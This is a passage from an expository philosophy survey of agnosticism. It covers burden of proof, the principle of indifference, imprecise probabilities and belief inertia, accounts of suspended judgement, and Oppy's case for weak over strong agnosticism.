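People often settle these disputes with slogans such as *whoever asserts must prove*, which goes back to a maxim of Roman law. Flew saw that this slogan gives no guidance by itself, because with a little ingenuity either side can phrase its view as an assertion. It is also false of many ordinary claims. A stranger who says that his name is Chris doesn't have to prove it, and neither does someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct. If anyone has to give an argument, it is the person who objects. On the other hand, someone who denies that the Crimean War happened does have to argue for that denial. The philosopher William Lycan thought that anyone who calls something impossible also has to argue for it, unless the impossibility is obvious.

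Aijaz and colleagues retell a story about the pianist Edward Steuermann. After a concert, a man told him he had written an essay to demonstrate why nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann replied that he did play it from memory. The man thought for a moment and said, "You're lying". The other people at the concert could take Steuermann's word for it, because he was an authority on his own playing. But to convince this man, he would have had to play it for him. Whether Steuermann had to defend his claim depended on whom he was trying to persuade.

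The maxim also fails when the other side has better access to the facts. In most countries, if a taxpayer can't prove what she earned, the tax office's assessment stands. The office makes the assertion, but the taxpayer kept the records. Dare and Kingsbury count this as a rare case in which an uneven burden helps to uncover the truth. The usual rule for used cars, however, puts the burden on the buyer, who knows less about the car than the seller but has a better motive to find out what is wrong with it.

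Dare and Kingsbury think that new and established scientific theories have the same burden of proof, but that supporters of an established theory have already done most of their work. This explains why a new theory's burden may seem heavier, and why supporters of the established one can often cite old results while their rivals have to run new experiments. On this view, a consensus can't make up for missing evidence. If a theory became established without good evidence, its supporters still have to provide it.

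*Hitchens's razor*, named after the journalist Christopher Hitchens, is the rule that "what can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence." Whether the rule is right depends on what "dismissed" means. If it means refusing to discuss the claim, the rule is a sensible way to save time. If it means not believing the claim, the rule is usually right, although an assertion by an honest and well-informed person is itself some evidence. But if it means *denying* the claim, the rule is wrong. Before a coin is tossed, we have no evidence that it will land heads and none that it will land tails, but we can't deny both, because it will land on one of them.

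Some critics object that Hitchens offered no evidence for his razor, so by its own standard we may dismiss it. This objection is unfair to the razor as a rule of debate, because such a rule is a policy, and as Flew said of presumptions, we judge policies by whether they serve our aims. The objection has more force against the razor as a rule of belief, because a rule about what is reasonable to believe needs a defence.

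The slogan that *you cannot prove a negative* is false in mathematics, where Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number. If there were one, we could multiply all the primes together and add 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes would leave a remainder of 1, so it would have a prime factor that was not among them, which contradicts the assumption that we had multiplied them all. We can also prove that there is no milk in the refrigerator by looking, if "prove" has the ordinary sense that Flew gave it. And every claim is equivalent to a negative one, since "it is raining" means the same as "it is false that it is not raining", so if nobody could prove a negative, nobody could prove anything.

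The slogan makes some practical sense. Somebody who says that the Crimean War was faked can dismiss every document as a fake too. Aijaz and colleagues conclude that we should ask him for his evidence, because trying to refute him will almost certainly fail. That is a good reason to have him make his case first, but the reason to deny his claim is that it is wildly improbable and that a real war would leave the sort of records we have.

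### Does a discussion need a burden of proof?

In 2007 Hahn and Oaksford argued that writers on argument had borrowed the burden of proof from law too hastily. A court needs a threshold because it has to reach a verdict. Two people discussing whether a claim is true may only want to become more or less confident in it, which requires no threshold. Aijaz and colleagues quote Hahn and Oaksford as connecting burdens with "a threshold degree of conviction above which an action should be adopted".

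Walton and Macagno reply that everyday arguments have the same basic structure as trials. They develop an example from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which A wants M to invest in a property and B is against it. M will invest only if he is convinced it would be profitable, so B wins if nobody says anything. A reports that a town planner expects prices to rise. B points out that the planner is A's brother-in-law. A admits this, but says that many other experts agree. A and B take turns having to answer each other, but throughout the exchange it is A who has to convince M.

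The example shows that the burden of proof exists outside courts, but M is also making a decision, and Hahn and Oaksford allow for a threshold in such cases. If he only wanted to know how likely prices were to rise, he could raise his estimate when he heard about the planner, lower it when he heard about the brother-in-law, and raise it again when he heard about the other experts. He would not need to declare A or B the winner. But he would need an estimate to start from, and neither A nor B could provide one by showing that the other had the burden of proof.

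## Degrees of belief when neither side has evidence

Before anyone tells M about the property market, he might consider a rise and a fall in prices equally probable. He would be following the *principle of indifference*, under which people should treat alternatives as equally probable if they know of no reason to expect one rather than another. The name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, though Odegard (2010), in *Ignorance and Equiprobability*, traces this version of the principle to Bernoulli. But prices could also stay the same, and if M counts that as a third alternative, the principle gives a rise a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2.

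### Counting the alternatives

Suppose someone has no evidence about whether anything created the universe, and so gives each alternative the same probability. If her alternatives are "a creator" and "no creator", each has a probability of 1/2. If they are "one creator", "several creators" and "no creator", each has a probability of 1/3, and the probability of some creator rises to 2/3. An atheist with no more evidence than she has could divide them into "a creator", "a universe that began without one" and "a universe that has always existed", which makes the probability of a creator 1/3.

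Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, gives a similar example with an urn of a hundred marbles of unknown colours. The next marble has a 1/2 chance of being black if the alternatives are "black" and "not black", but a 1/11 chance if they are the eleven basic colour words of English.

Finding the most natural list of alternatives is hard, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory shows. In the version in Bradley's *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022), a factory makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 metres, and we know nothing else about their sizes. How probable is it that the next box will have sides of at most 1 metre? The lengths from 0 to 1 metre make up half of the range, so the answer seems to be 1/2. But we could also describe the boxes by the area of a face, which can be up to 4 square metres. A box has sides of at most 1 metre exactly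 when its faces are at most 1 square metre, and that is a quarter of the range, so the answer seems to be 1/4. By volume, which can be up to 8 cubic metres, it would be 1/8.

Some defenders of the principle reply that we can learn from our evidence which description to use. If we were told that the factory makes boxes of random side length, we should be indifferent between lengths and work out the probabilities of areas from that. This is reasonable if the description is based on how the machines work. If it only reflects how somebody wrote the catalogue, our probabilities depend on that person's habits.

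The choice of alternatives also affects what people can learn. Suppose someone is about to toss a coin of unknown bias ten times. If all 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails are equally probable, then after nine heads in a row the tenth toss still has a 1/2 chance of heads, because the two remaining sequences are equally probable and only one ends in heads. As the philosopher Rudolf Carnap noted, someone who starts this way can never learn about the coin from tossing it. Now suppose instead that the possible *totals*, from no heads to ten, are equally probable. Ten heads then has a probability of 1/11, while nine heads followed by a tail has a probability of only 1/110, because it is one of ten equally probable ways to get nine heads. After nine heads in a row, the tenth toss therefore has a 10/11 chance of heads. Both approaches are indifferent between their alternatives, and both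 give the first toss a 1/2 chance of heads.

The answer of 10/11 is an instance of Laplace's *rule of succession*. If every possible bias is equally probable beforehand, then after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses

$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

### Balanced evidence and no evidence

Even when 1/2 seems right, it can describe two different situations. Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and nobody has tossed or examined a second coin. Most people would give each coin a 1/2 chance of landing heads next time. Keynes thought the two cases differ in the *weight* of the evidence, which grows as relevant evidence comes in, whether or not the probability changes. With more evidence, he wrote, "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion."

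The difference shows up when somebody tosses the coins again. By Laplace's rule, the probabilities change as follows:

| New tosses | Coin with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | Coin nobody has tossed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One head | 50.05% | 67% |
| Ten heads in a row | 50.5% | 92% |

People who want to express every belief as a single number therefore reply that they can still represent weight. It appears in how stable the number for the next toss would be under new evidence, which philosophers call its *resilience*, rather than in the number itself.

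This reply works for coins because each toss is evidence about a bias that is still unknown. It works less well for a claim like the existence of God. Suppose one person has studied the arguments for decades and found them evenly balanced, while another has never heard any, and both are at 50%. If they then learn something three times as likely if God exists as if he doesn't, both should move to 75% under Bayes' theorem. The well-read person may move less in practice, because she has already counted most of the arguments that are new to the other person. But we can't tell from their probabilities and the likelihood ratio which of them has more evidence.

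The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) objects that resilience also can't justify many people's preference for betting on the familiar coin. Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known example of such a preference in 1961. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both preferences. If $r$, $b$ and $y$ are the probabilities of the colours, the first preference requires $r > b$, but the second requires $b + y > r + y$, so $b > r$.

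People with these preferences seem to be avoiding bets whose odds they don't know. They may also suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the number of blue marbles, an explanation the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein have defended. It is unclear whether the preferences are reasonable, so they only weakly support a new theory of belief. The difference between the coins is stronger support, because it exists whether or not anybody bets.

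### Sets of probabilities

The philosopher Adam Elga describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. James Joyce, following earlier work by Isaac Levi and others, concludes that people with such evidence should have imprecise degrees of belief instead of exact ones. Elga quotes him in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* as calling these "the proper response to unspecific evidence", but disagrees.

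On this view, a *set* of probability functions represents a person's state of belief. Each function gives an exact probability to every claim, and the person's opinions are those that all the functions share. For the well-tested coin, every function gives heads a probability close to 1/2. For the coin nobody has tossed, the functions' probabilities for heads cover everything between 0 and 1. When new evidence arrives, the person updates each function using Bayes' theorem.

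This seems to capture suspension of judgement better than the number 1/2 does. Someone who gives God's existence a probability of exactly 1/2 should be happy to pay 49 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if God exists, but someone whose set of probabilities covers the whole range from 0 to 1 doesn't have to bet on either side at any price. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, argues that we start out uncertain, and that being able to treat a claim like a bet with known odds is "a cognitive achievement". He complains that the principle of indifference makes this achievement trivial.

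Elga objects that such a person could turn down free money. Suppose someone offers her two bets on the untested coin, one after the other. The first loses 10 dollars on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Her committee disagrees about each bet, so she may refuse both, although accepting both would win her 5 dollars however the coin landed. Other philosophers have found decision rules for sets of probabilities that forbid her to refuse both, and Elga has acknowledged this. In any case, the example is about how to act on a set of probabilities, and it doesn't show that her evidence justified an exact number.

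### Why complete ignorance never ends

A more serious problem, which philosophers call *belief inertia*, is that a person whose set covers everything between 0 and 1 may never learn anything. This follows from Bayes' theorem, which multiplies each member's prior odds by the likelihood ratio, $L$.

For any odds $o$, some member started with odds of $o/L$, because the set included all odds, and that member now has odds of $o$. So the new set includes all odds too. Suppose a man in a warehouse starts with the complete range of probabilities for rain, and a colleague comes in with a wet coat, which has a likelihood ratio of 12. The member who gave rain a probability of 7.7% now gives it 50%, and the one who gave it 0.08% now gives it about 1%. Every member has become more confident of rain, but their probabilities still cover everything between 0 and 1, as they would even if the likelihood ratio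 were a million.

If the members had started between 10% and 90%, they would have moved to between 57% and 99%. After a second, independent sign of the same strength, they would all have been above 94%. So one remedy is to leave out members with extreme starting opinions.

This remedy fails for the untested coin, however. Vallinder proves that even if every member starts within a limited range, such as 10% to 90%, no sequence of tosses can be sure to narrow it. The trouble is that members can differ in how stubborn they are as well as in where they start. Bradley describes each member by a starting probability $\gamma$ and a stubbornness $\lambda$, which acts like a number of imaginary earlier tosses:

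$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{\gamma\lambda + h}{\lambda + n}$$

Suppose two members of the set both start at 80%. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the one with $\lambda = 2$ has fallen to 50.1%, but the one with $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$ is still at almost 80%. More tosses would eventually bring that one down too, but the set includes others with even larger $\lambda$, which fall more slowly.

Bradley's remedy is to put a maximum on $\lambda$. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the members' probabilities then lie between

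$$\frac{h}{n+\lambda_{\max}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{h+\lambda_{\max}}{n+\lambda_{\max}}$$

If the maximum is 10, the range after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is 49.5% to 50.5%. If the maximum is 1,000, the range is 25% to 75%, and more tosses will narrow it. In both cases, the range before the first toss is everything between 0% and 100%, so a person can begin with no opinion about the next toss and still learn from experience.

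Bradley's remedy doesn't help with a single claim like the existence of God if all the probability functions in an agnostic's set agree on how probable the evidence is with and without him. The evidence then multiplies the odds in every function by the same ratio, so none responds less than the others, and a range that covered every probability between 0 and 1 still does. For evidence to narrow the range, the agnostic has to leave out starting probabilities close to 0 and 1, which means she already has some opinion about how probable God is.

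Joyce accepts inertia in the most extreme cases. If we know nothing at all about a coin's bias, he says, we also don't know how the results of tosses should change our opinions about it. That is a strange view to hold after watching 1,000 tosses, but an example from Bradley makes it more plausible. Suppose someone tells us only that there are four claims, A, B, C and D, and then that A is true. Nobody could say how this should affect our confidence in B. Such complete ignorance is rare, since we usually know at least that the tosses are of the same coin.

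Vallinder argues that Joyce can't confine the problem to rare cases. Joyce wants people's sets to include every probability function that their evidence doesn't rule out, and before they have any evidence, that is nearly all of them. Vallinder concludes that people would have to keep a complete range for every claim unless their evidence logically settled it. A person who had seen the sun rise every day of her life would have no definite view on whether it would rise tomorrow. If Joyce restricts the set to avoid this, he goes beyond the evidence, which is what he criticized the principle of indifference for doing. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* treats this dilemma as a threat to the view that beliefs should reflect only evidence.

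One proposed solution is to remove any member of the set that gave a very low probability to what has since happened. Vallinder objects that the final set could depend on the order in which the evidence arrived, and that every member might be removed. Another is to keep every member but give some more weight as evidence comes in. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, a person could then be more confident that the right probability of heads is between 48% and 52% than that it is above 60%. Vallinder finds this approach promising but undeveloped.

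It would be simpler to admit that some starting opinions are unreasonable even though no evidence rules them out. Bradley thinks that how fast a person should learn depends partly on how much risk of error they will accept. That seems right, but it implies that evidence alone can't determine what to believe. Someone who uses a restricted set has to defend the restriction, just as someone who uses a single number has to defend that number.

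### A coin that tells you nothing

The philosopher Roger White published another objection in 2010. Suppose a host picks a claim, $X$, that he knows to be true or false but that a player knows nothing about. He writes whichever of $X$ and not-$X$ is true on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. He paints over the coin's markings so that only the writing shows, then tosses it. Before the player looks at the coin, she should give heads a probability of exactly 1/2.

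She looks and sees $X$. If $X$ is true, it is on the heads side, so the coin has landed heads. If $X$ is false, the coin has landed tails. So heads is now exactly as probable as $X$:

$$P(\text{heads} \mid X \text{ is showing}) = P(X)$$

The player's set covers the whole range for $X$, so it now covers the whole range for heads as well. If she had seen not-$X$, the probability of heads would have been $1 - P(X)$, which also covers the whole range. So whichever she sees, her opinion about a fair coin goes from precise to completely vague, a widening called *dilation*.

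White thinks this breaks the Reflection Principle, which holds that people who know what they will reasonably believe later should believe it now. It also seems wrong that seeing $X$ should affect her opinion at all, since she has no idea whether $X$ is true.

But each member of the committee responds sensibly. A member who thinks $X$ is 90% likely should think heads is 90% likely after seeing $X$ and 10% likely after seeing not-$X$. These outcomes are equally probable, so they average to the member's original 50%. The two results also differ in more than the writing. The members who become more confident of heads after seeing $X$ are those who would have become less confident after seeing not-$X$, so only the range is the same. Topey is unconvinced, and argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that defenders of Joyce's account must either reject the principle for good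 reason or accept a precise probability in White's case.

The puzzle shows at least that the width of a range is a poor measure of how much evidence a person has. The player has gained information, yet her range has become wider. Conflicting evidence can also produce a wide range. If two reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, we have more evidence than if nobody had examined it, but our view of the next toss may be no more definite.

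### Can a Bayesian be agnostic?

Van Fraassen proposed representing agnosticism about a claim as a range of probabilities from 0 up to some higher number. Hájek (1998), in *Agnosticism meets Bayesianism*, objected that such an agnostic could never come to believe the claim, because a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Suppose an agnostic's range for God's existence is 0 to 50%, and she witnesses something 1,000 times as probable if God exists. Her range becomes 0 to 99.9%, which still includes certainty that there is no God. Evidence of the same strength *against* God would give her a range of 0 to 0.1%, which is close enough to denial to make her an atheist.

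Bradley Monton replied in the same issue of *Analysis* with "Bayesian Agnosticism and Constructive Empiricism" (1998). Constructive empiricism is van Fraassen's view that scientists can accept a theory while remaining agnostic about the unobservable things it describes. Van Fraassen can answer the objection because he does not think that rational people must always use Bayes' theorem to change their minds. An agnostic could then abandon her zero after a sufficiently impressive experience, but she could no longer use Bayes' theorem to determine when an experience was impressive enough.

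Hájek's objection doesn't apply to an agnostic whose range of probabilities leaves out the extremes. If she gives God's existence a probability of between 20% and 70%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 12 raises that range to between 75% and 97%. So a Bayesian can be an agnostic and still learn from evidence, provided she doesn't begin in complete ignorance.

### Suspension at any probability

Jane Friedman argued in "Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief" (2013) that suspending judgement isn't a degree of belief. Among other views, she rejects the one that belief is a probability of 1, denial is a probability of 0, and suspension is anything in between. According to *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022), she holds that people sometimes have to give a claim a probability of 0 but may still suspend judgement about it. For example, if a dart with an infinitely fine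 point is equally likely to hit any of the infinitely many points on a line, the probability that it hits the exact midpoint is 0. Yet it has to hit some point, so someone who hasn't seen the throw might reasonably leave open that it hit the midpoint.

*Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* replies that Friedman's argument conflates two notions of rationality and two ways of lacking evidence. In the dart example, we have no evidence about where the dart landed but excellent evidence about how probable each point was. If lacking evidence means having nothing that bears on a claim, we don't lack evidence about the claim that the dart landed on the midpoint.

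A similar problem arises without infinities. Suppose a person has no evidence about ten unrelated claims, gives each a probability of 1/2, and may suspend judgement about each. The probability that all ten are true is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, and the probability that at least one is true is about 99.9%. Someone who identifies belief with a high enough probability has to say that the person should deny that all ten are true. Someone who thinks like Oppy's agnostic about lottery tickets can say that the person may also suspend judgement about whether all ten are true, since she has learned nothing about any of the claims.

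In *Rational requirements for suspended judgment*, Rosa compares defining belief by a threshold of probability with using a logic of belief. He thinks both approaches face strong objections but share a core of requirements on agnostics. It may be impossible to settle more than that without deciding whether a low probability is enough for denial. In *What is Wrong with Agnostic Belief?*, Avnur (2020) says an agnostic should hold that the evidence does not sufficiently indicate an answer either way. This is an opinion about the evidence, and no probability for the claim itself can express it.

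### Ignorance that doesn't add up

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, draws a different conclusion from the cube factory. He keeps the principle of indifference and gives up the assumption that its results are probabilities. If we are completely ignorant about whether there is one creator, several or none, we should have the same degree of belief, $I$, in each. We are just as ignorant about whether there is *some* creator, so that gets $I$ as well:

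$$I(\text{one or several}) = I(\text{one}) = I(\text{several}) = I(\text{none})$$

Probabilities can't behave this way. The probability of "one or several" is the probability of "one" plus the probability of "several", so if all three were equal, each would be 0. The probability of "none" would also be 0, and the total would be 0 instead of 1. Norton concludes that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution. For the cubes, our degree of belief that the side is at most 1 metre should be the same however we describe the boxes.

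A set of probabilities can come close to this, since the set of all probability functions gives each of these claims the same range, from 0 to 1. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, finds that imprecise probabilities mostly agree with Norton's account, though one of his criteria needs to be reworded or dropped. But Bradley reports a theorem that only the set of all probability functions treats every possible redescription alike, and a person who starts with that set can't learn from evidence. So anyone who wants to represent equal ignorance about everything has to give up learning by Bayes' theorem.

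Some statisticians have recently tried to avoid this choice by using a different method of learning. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) asks how our assessments of a die could be the same when we know nothing about it as when we are sure it is fair. In *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026), Martin, Prim and colleagues replace probabilities of hypotheses with degrees of possibility. The possibility of "$A$ or $B$" is the larger of the possibilities of $A$ and $B$, not their sum. Before any evidence, "one creator", "several creators" and "no creator" can all have a possibility of 1, and so can "some creator". The support for a claim is 1 minus the possibility of its denial, so none of the four has any support. This result is close to what Norton wanted, and dividing the alternatives differently does not change it.

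A hypothesis loses possibility when it fits the data badly, and this calculation needs no prior probability. After ten heads in ten tosses, the possibility that a coin is fair falls to about 0.2%, because a fair coin gives a result that extreme only twice in 1,024 runs. *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (2025) reports a similar advantage for conformal prediction, which forecasts the next observation by checking which values would look unusual among earlier ones. It gives a useful forecast without any prior information, while a set of all possible priors does not.

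These methods need a model of how the data arise. We have one for coin tosses, but there is no agreed model of how probable our universe would be with or without a creator. The methods also can't choose between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Martin and colleagues adapt an example from Karl Popper that compares the hypothesis that all swans are white with the hypothesis that swans are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. However many white swans people see in Raleigh, a Bayesian who starts out preferring one hypothesis will keep preferring it just as strongly. Without prior information, Martin and colleagues' own method would leave both hypotheses fully possible and neither supported.

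It would give the same result for McLaughlin's three-headed hippogriff, since nobody has observed anything that fits badly with its existence. That would be reasonable for someone who knew nothing about animals or planets. The rest of us have to use what we know about them to deny that the hippogriff exists. Similarly, an agnostic who claims to be completely ignorant about God has to explain why nothing she knows bears on whether God exists.

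## Whether agnosticism is required, permitted or mistaken

Most agnostics have thought about the order of the universe, the suffering in it and the arguments on both sides, and still neither believe that God exists nor deny it. Whether reasonable people must, may or should not take this position depends partly on what suspending judgement is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### What it takes to suspend judgement

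Suspending judgement must be more than lacking a belief, since rocks lack beliefs too. Ferrari and Incurvati (2021), in *The Varieties of Agnosticism*, discuss two harder examples from Jane Friedman. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgement, because they could not have understood the question. A woman so afraid of spiders that she can't bear to think about them refuses to form any belief about whether they have good eyesight, but she hasn't suspended judgement either. Ferrari and Incurvati answer that an agnostic has to understand the question, consider it and refrain from both answers. The agnostic also commits herself to not being committed either way, which she can express by replying "can't say".

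Freitag and Zinke (2026), in *Suspension and Scepticism*, defend an even simpler account. They argue that the ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics, and Descartes with his method of doubt, wanted people to refrain from belief and denial, not to adopt some further attitude. Friedman thinks that suspending judgement is a further attitude, and asks what the point of it is. Poor evidence explains why a person shouldn't believe, but not why she should do anything more than that. Friedman answers that to suspend judgement is to be inquiring, with the aim of finding out the answer. *Suspended Judgment* (2013), also by Friedman, adds that someone in this state may favour one side as long as she hasn't decided. Matthew McGrath, in *Being Neutral* (2021), takes "suspend" more literally. He thinks a person who suspends judgement puts off judging until later, or until some condition holds, much as a group might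 suspend a meeting.

Wagner (2024), in *Committing to Indecision*, describes two people about whom these accounts disagree. Uriah, an amateur astronomer, has been reading theories about what, if anything, happened before the Big Bang. None has convinced him yet, and he is still looking. Agnes, a physicist, worked on the same question for decades. She has concluded that science will never answer it, and regards the matter as closed. Wagner thinks Agnes has suspended judgement by committing herself to being undecided, while Uriah merely has no opinion so far.

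| What suspending judgement is | Uriah suspends | Agnes suspends |
|---|---|---|
| Refraining from belief and denial | Yes | Yes |
| Inquiring into the question | Yes | No |
| Putting off judgement | Yes, if he is waiting for a better theory | No |
| Committing oneself to being undecided | No | Yes |

It would be odd to say that Agnes is not an agnostic about the Big Bang, which counts against defining agnosticism by inquiry or delay. McGrath agrees, and uses "agnosticism" to mean a level of confidence too low for belief and too high for denial. Agnes and Uriah can both be agnostics in this sense. So can someone who is asleep, a test case in Rosa's *How should we ascribe the third stance?* (2025). A sleeping person can be undecided about whether God exists without performing any act of suspending judgement. Rosa proposes saying that she is "in doubt" as to whether God exists.

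These distinctions matter because different reasons bear on each state. In one of McGrath's examples, a patient has some suspicious spots on her skin. Similar spots were harmless before, so she has good evidence that these are too, but a definitive test result will arrive in a few days, which is a good reason to put off judgement. As *Suspension in Inquiry* points out, this conflicts with the traditional view that what a person should believe now depends only on her present evidence. McGrath's solution is that the coming result gives the patient a reason to wait but no reason to be less confident. Conversely, suppose the only evidence of whether a politician ordered a prisoner's torture is a document that is about to be destroyed, and it makes his guilt about 50% likely. A person reading it should be undecided, but she has no reason to wait.

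Someone who decides at twenty to put off thinking about God until she is older may be sensible, whatever the evidence is like today. But the dispute over agnosticism is mostly about people who have already thought about whether God exists. For the purposes of that dispute, anyone who has considered the question and neither believes nor denies that God exists counts as an agnostic.

She can still be wrong to do so. Simion (2024), in *Permissible Suspension and Evidence Resistance*, treats suspending judgement about well-supported claims as a typical way of resisting evidence. McGrath gives the example of a politician who suspends judgement on climate change to avoid feeling pressure to act against donors' wishes. It is harder to give a general rule for when suspension is proper. The philosopher Ernest Sosa has proposed one, but Bernecker and Rosa (2025), in *On the accuracy and aptness of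 suspension*, argue that it makes proper suspension too easy in some cases and too hard in others.

### The case that everyone must be agnostic

In *Weak Agnosticism Defended*, Oppy distinguishes *strong agnosticism*, the view that reasonable people must suspend judgement about God, from *weak agnosticism*, the view that they may. A believer can accept weak agnosticism, but if she accepts strong agnosticism, she has to admit that her own belief is unreasonable. Oppy set out to defend the strong view, but David Lewis and other colleagues convinced him that it was hopeless. His article still gives the best case for it that he could find.

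If one or more beings created the universe, they would need great power and knowledge, but perhaps not unlimited power and knowledge. It isn't obvious that a creator would have to know everything about the arithmetic of infinite numbers, or be able to make a second world. The mixture of good and evil we observe seems to fit an indifferent or even malicious creator at least as well as a perfectly good one. There may also have been no creator. If the universe needs a creator, that creator would seem to need one too, and if this series can stop somewhere, it can stop at the universe.

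A believer might answer that the Bible tells us which creator is the real one. But someone who thought that a malicious being made the world would see the Bible as a sign of that being's cunning. Oppy's strong agnostic therefore leaves out scripture and religious experience, and counts only evidence that believers and non-believers both recognise as such. She concludes that this evidence supports the existence of God no better than it supports many incompatible hypotheses. Her argument has two premises:

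1. If the available evidence supports several incompatible hypotheses equally well, one ought to suspend judgement about all of them.
2. How well evidence supports a hypothesis does not depend on anyone's background assumptions.

She needs the second premise because a theist could otherwise say that the evidence favours God once we interpret it with the right assumptions.

This argument would also make us suspend judgement about things that nobody seriously doubts. When a colleague stubs his toe and winces, we believe that he is in pain. The hypothesis that he is a machine without feelings, built to wince at the right moments, fits his behaviour equally well. Similarly, the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, with our memories already in place, fits our evidence as well as the belief that it is older. If we may use only evidence that every side recognises, and the sceptic counts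 as a side, we have to suspend judgement about whether other people have minds and whether there was a yesterday. Most philosophers would take this as a reason to reject the argument.

The strong agnostic could appeal to her rule against hypotheses that make their believer special, but she has no evidence for that rule. If she may rely on it without evidence, a theist can ask why he may not rely on the existence of God without evidence. She might reply that any reasonable person has to accept her rule, while even the theist admits that reasonable people need not share his belief. She could conclude that he must regard his belief as an arbitrary choice among equals, and that nobody can sincerely believe something on that basis. Oppy thinks this is only partly right. A theist does have to admit that no neutral consideration favours his view over those of reasonable opponents, but everyone who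 isn't a sceptic has to admit the same about their own views. One's own view isn't probably false just because its rivals are equally good by neutral standards.

Oppy concludes that the two premises can't both be true. If "the available evidence" includes a person's background assumptions, the first premise is correct but the second is false, and a theist's evidence may well favour God. If it leaves them out, the first premise is false, because it would forbid us to believe in other minds. He suspects that strong agnosticism is attractive because people confuse the rules of debate with the rules of belief. A debater makes no progress with premises that her opponent rejects, but she may still reasonably believe them.

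A strong agnostic might compromise by allowing only background assumptions that nearly everyone shares. Theists and atheists both assume that other people have minds, so we could believe this and still have to suspend judgement about God. But in many times and places nearly everyone has assumed that God exists. Agnosticism would then be obligatory in modern Sweden but not in medieval France, even if people in both places had otherwise the same evidence. So the compromise doesn't seem to answer Oppy's objection.

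The strong agnostic also assumes that the evidence fits the possible creators about equally well. Draper doubts this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He imagines a creator who is as powerful and knowledgeable as God but, like a playwright, cares more about a good story than about the welfare of its characters. He calls this hypothesis *aesthetic deism* and thinks it is at least as probable as omni-theism before we consider any evidence, because the two creators differ only in their motives. Good stories usually contain struggle and suffering. Suppose that the good and evil we observe are 20 times as probable if the playwright exists as if a morally perfect creator does, and that all the other evidence fits both equally well. The morally perfect creator then has a probability of at most 1 in 21, or about 5%, which seems a better reason for denial than for suspending judgement.

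Swinburne would object that the playwright is less probable to begin with, because we have to suppose he has some bad desire that keeps him from doing what is morally best. Draper answers that this objection works only if knowing that an action is good is enough to make someone want to do it. Many people know from experience that it isn't, though it is hard to say how far this applies to God.

### Keeping the view one already has

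Oppy bases weak agnosticism on *epistemic conservatism*, the principle that a person is justified in continuing to accept something unless she has a special reason to stop. He takes it from the philosopher Gilbert Harman's book *Change in View* (1986). Most people who believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia can't remember how they learned it. If people had to give up every belief they couldn't produce a justification for, they would have very few left, so Harman rejects that requirement. But he thinks people should give up a belief if they come to think that their reasons for it are no good, for instance if they discover that they learned all their geography from a novel.

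Oppy thinks that none of the arguments for or against God's existence would force a reasonable opponent to change her mind. By Harman's principle, the theist, the atheist and the agnostic may therefore all keep their views. Rowe similarly thought that some well-informed people are justified in believing that God exists, although he himself believed that God does not. He called this position "friendly atheism".

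Conservatism also explains why a weak agnostic can leave open whether God exists without doubting that there was a yesterday. She already believes there was a yesterday and has no special reason to stop. But she has no belief about the origin of the universe, and a reasonable person need not have an opinion about everything.

The philosopher Huw Price raised a problem for Harman's principle. Suppose we have always believed in Ralph, the Great One, and then meet people who believe instead in Stella, the Great One. Price says that keeping old beliefs may be a useful habit in general, but our long belief in Ralph gives us nothing to say in Ralph's favour. Oppy replies that it is enough to explain how Stella's followers went wrong, without having an argument that would persuade them. The explanation can even be one they would reject, as when theists say that sin has blinded atheists. He compares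 this with our trust that the future will resemble the past, which we keep even though nobody has found a defence of it that doesn't assume what it is meant to prove.

That comparison is weak because we hardly ever meet a reasonable person who expects the future to be unlike the past, whereas followers of Ralph meet followers of Stella all the time, and each group can explain away the other. Suppose there are ten incompatible religions with 100 followers each. If every follower keeps her belief and explains away the other nine religions, at least 900 of the 1,000 followers will go on believing something false. A follower who knows this needs some reason to think that her own religion is true, and her explanation of the others' errors doesn't provide one if it only protects her religion.

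The agnostic is safer from this objection than the believers are, since she has no belief about Ralph or Stella that could be false. But Harman's principle helps her less, because it is about when people may *continue* to accept something, and someone thinking about God for the first time has no position to continue. Oppy admits that his argument shows only that weak agnosticism is defensible if we accept this approach to belief.

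Weak agnosticism could also be right for another reason. Odoj describes three people who agree on how probable God's existence is but differ in how much they fear a false belief compared with missing a truth. If more than one of these attitudes is reasonable, agnosticism may be permissible for one person and denial for another. This holds whether or not anyone is entitled to keep a belief simply because she already has it.

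### Le Poidevin's argument

Le Poidevin argued for agnosticism as a thesis about knowledge. With "theism" in the broad sense that he gave it, his argument has four steps:

1. There is no firm basis for judging that either theism or atheism is more probable than the other before we consider the evidence.
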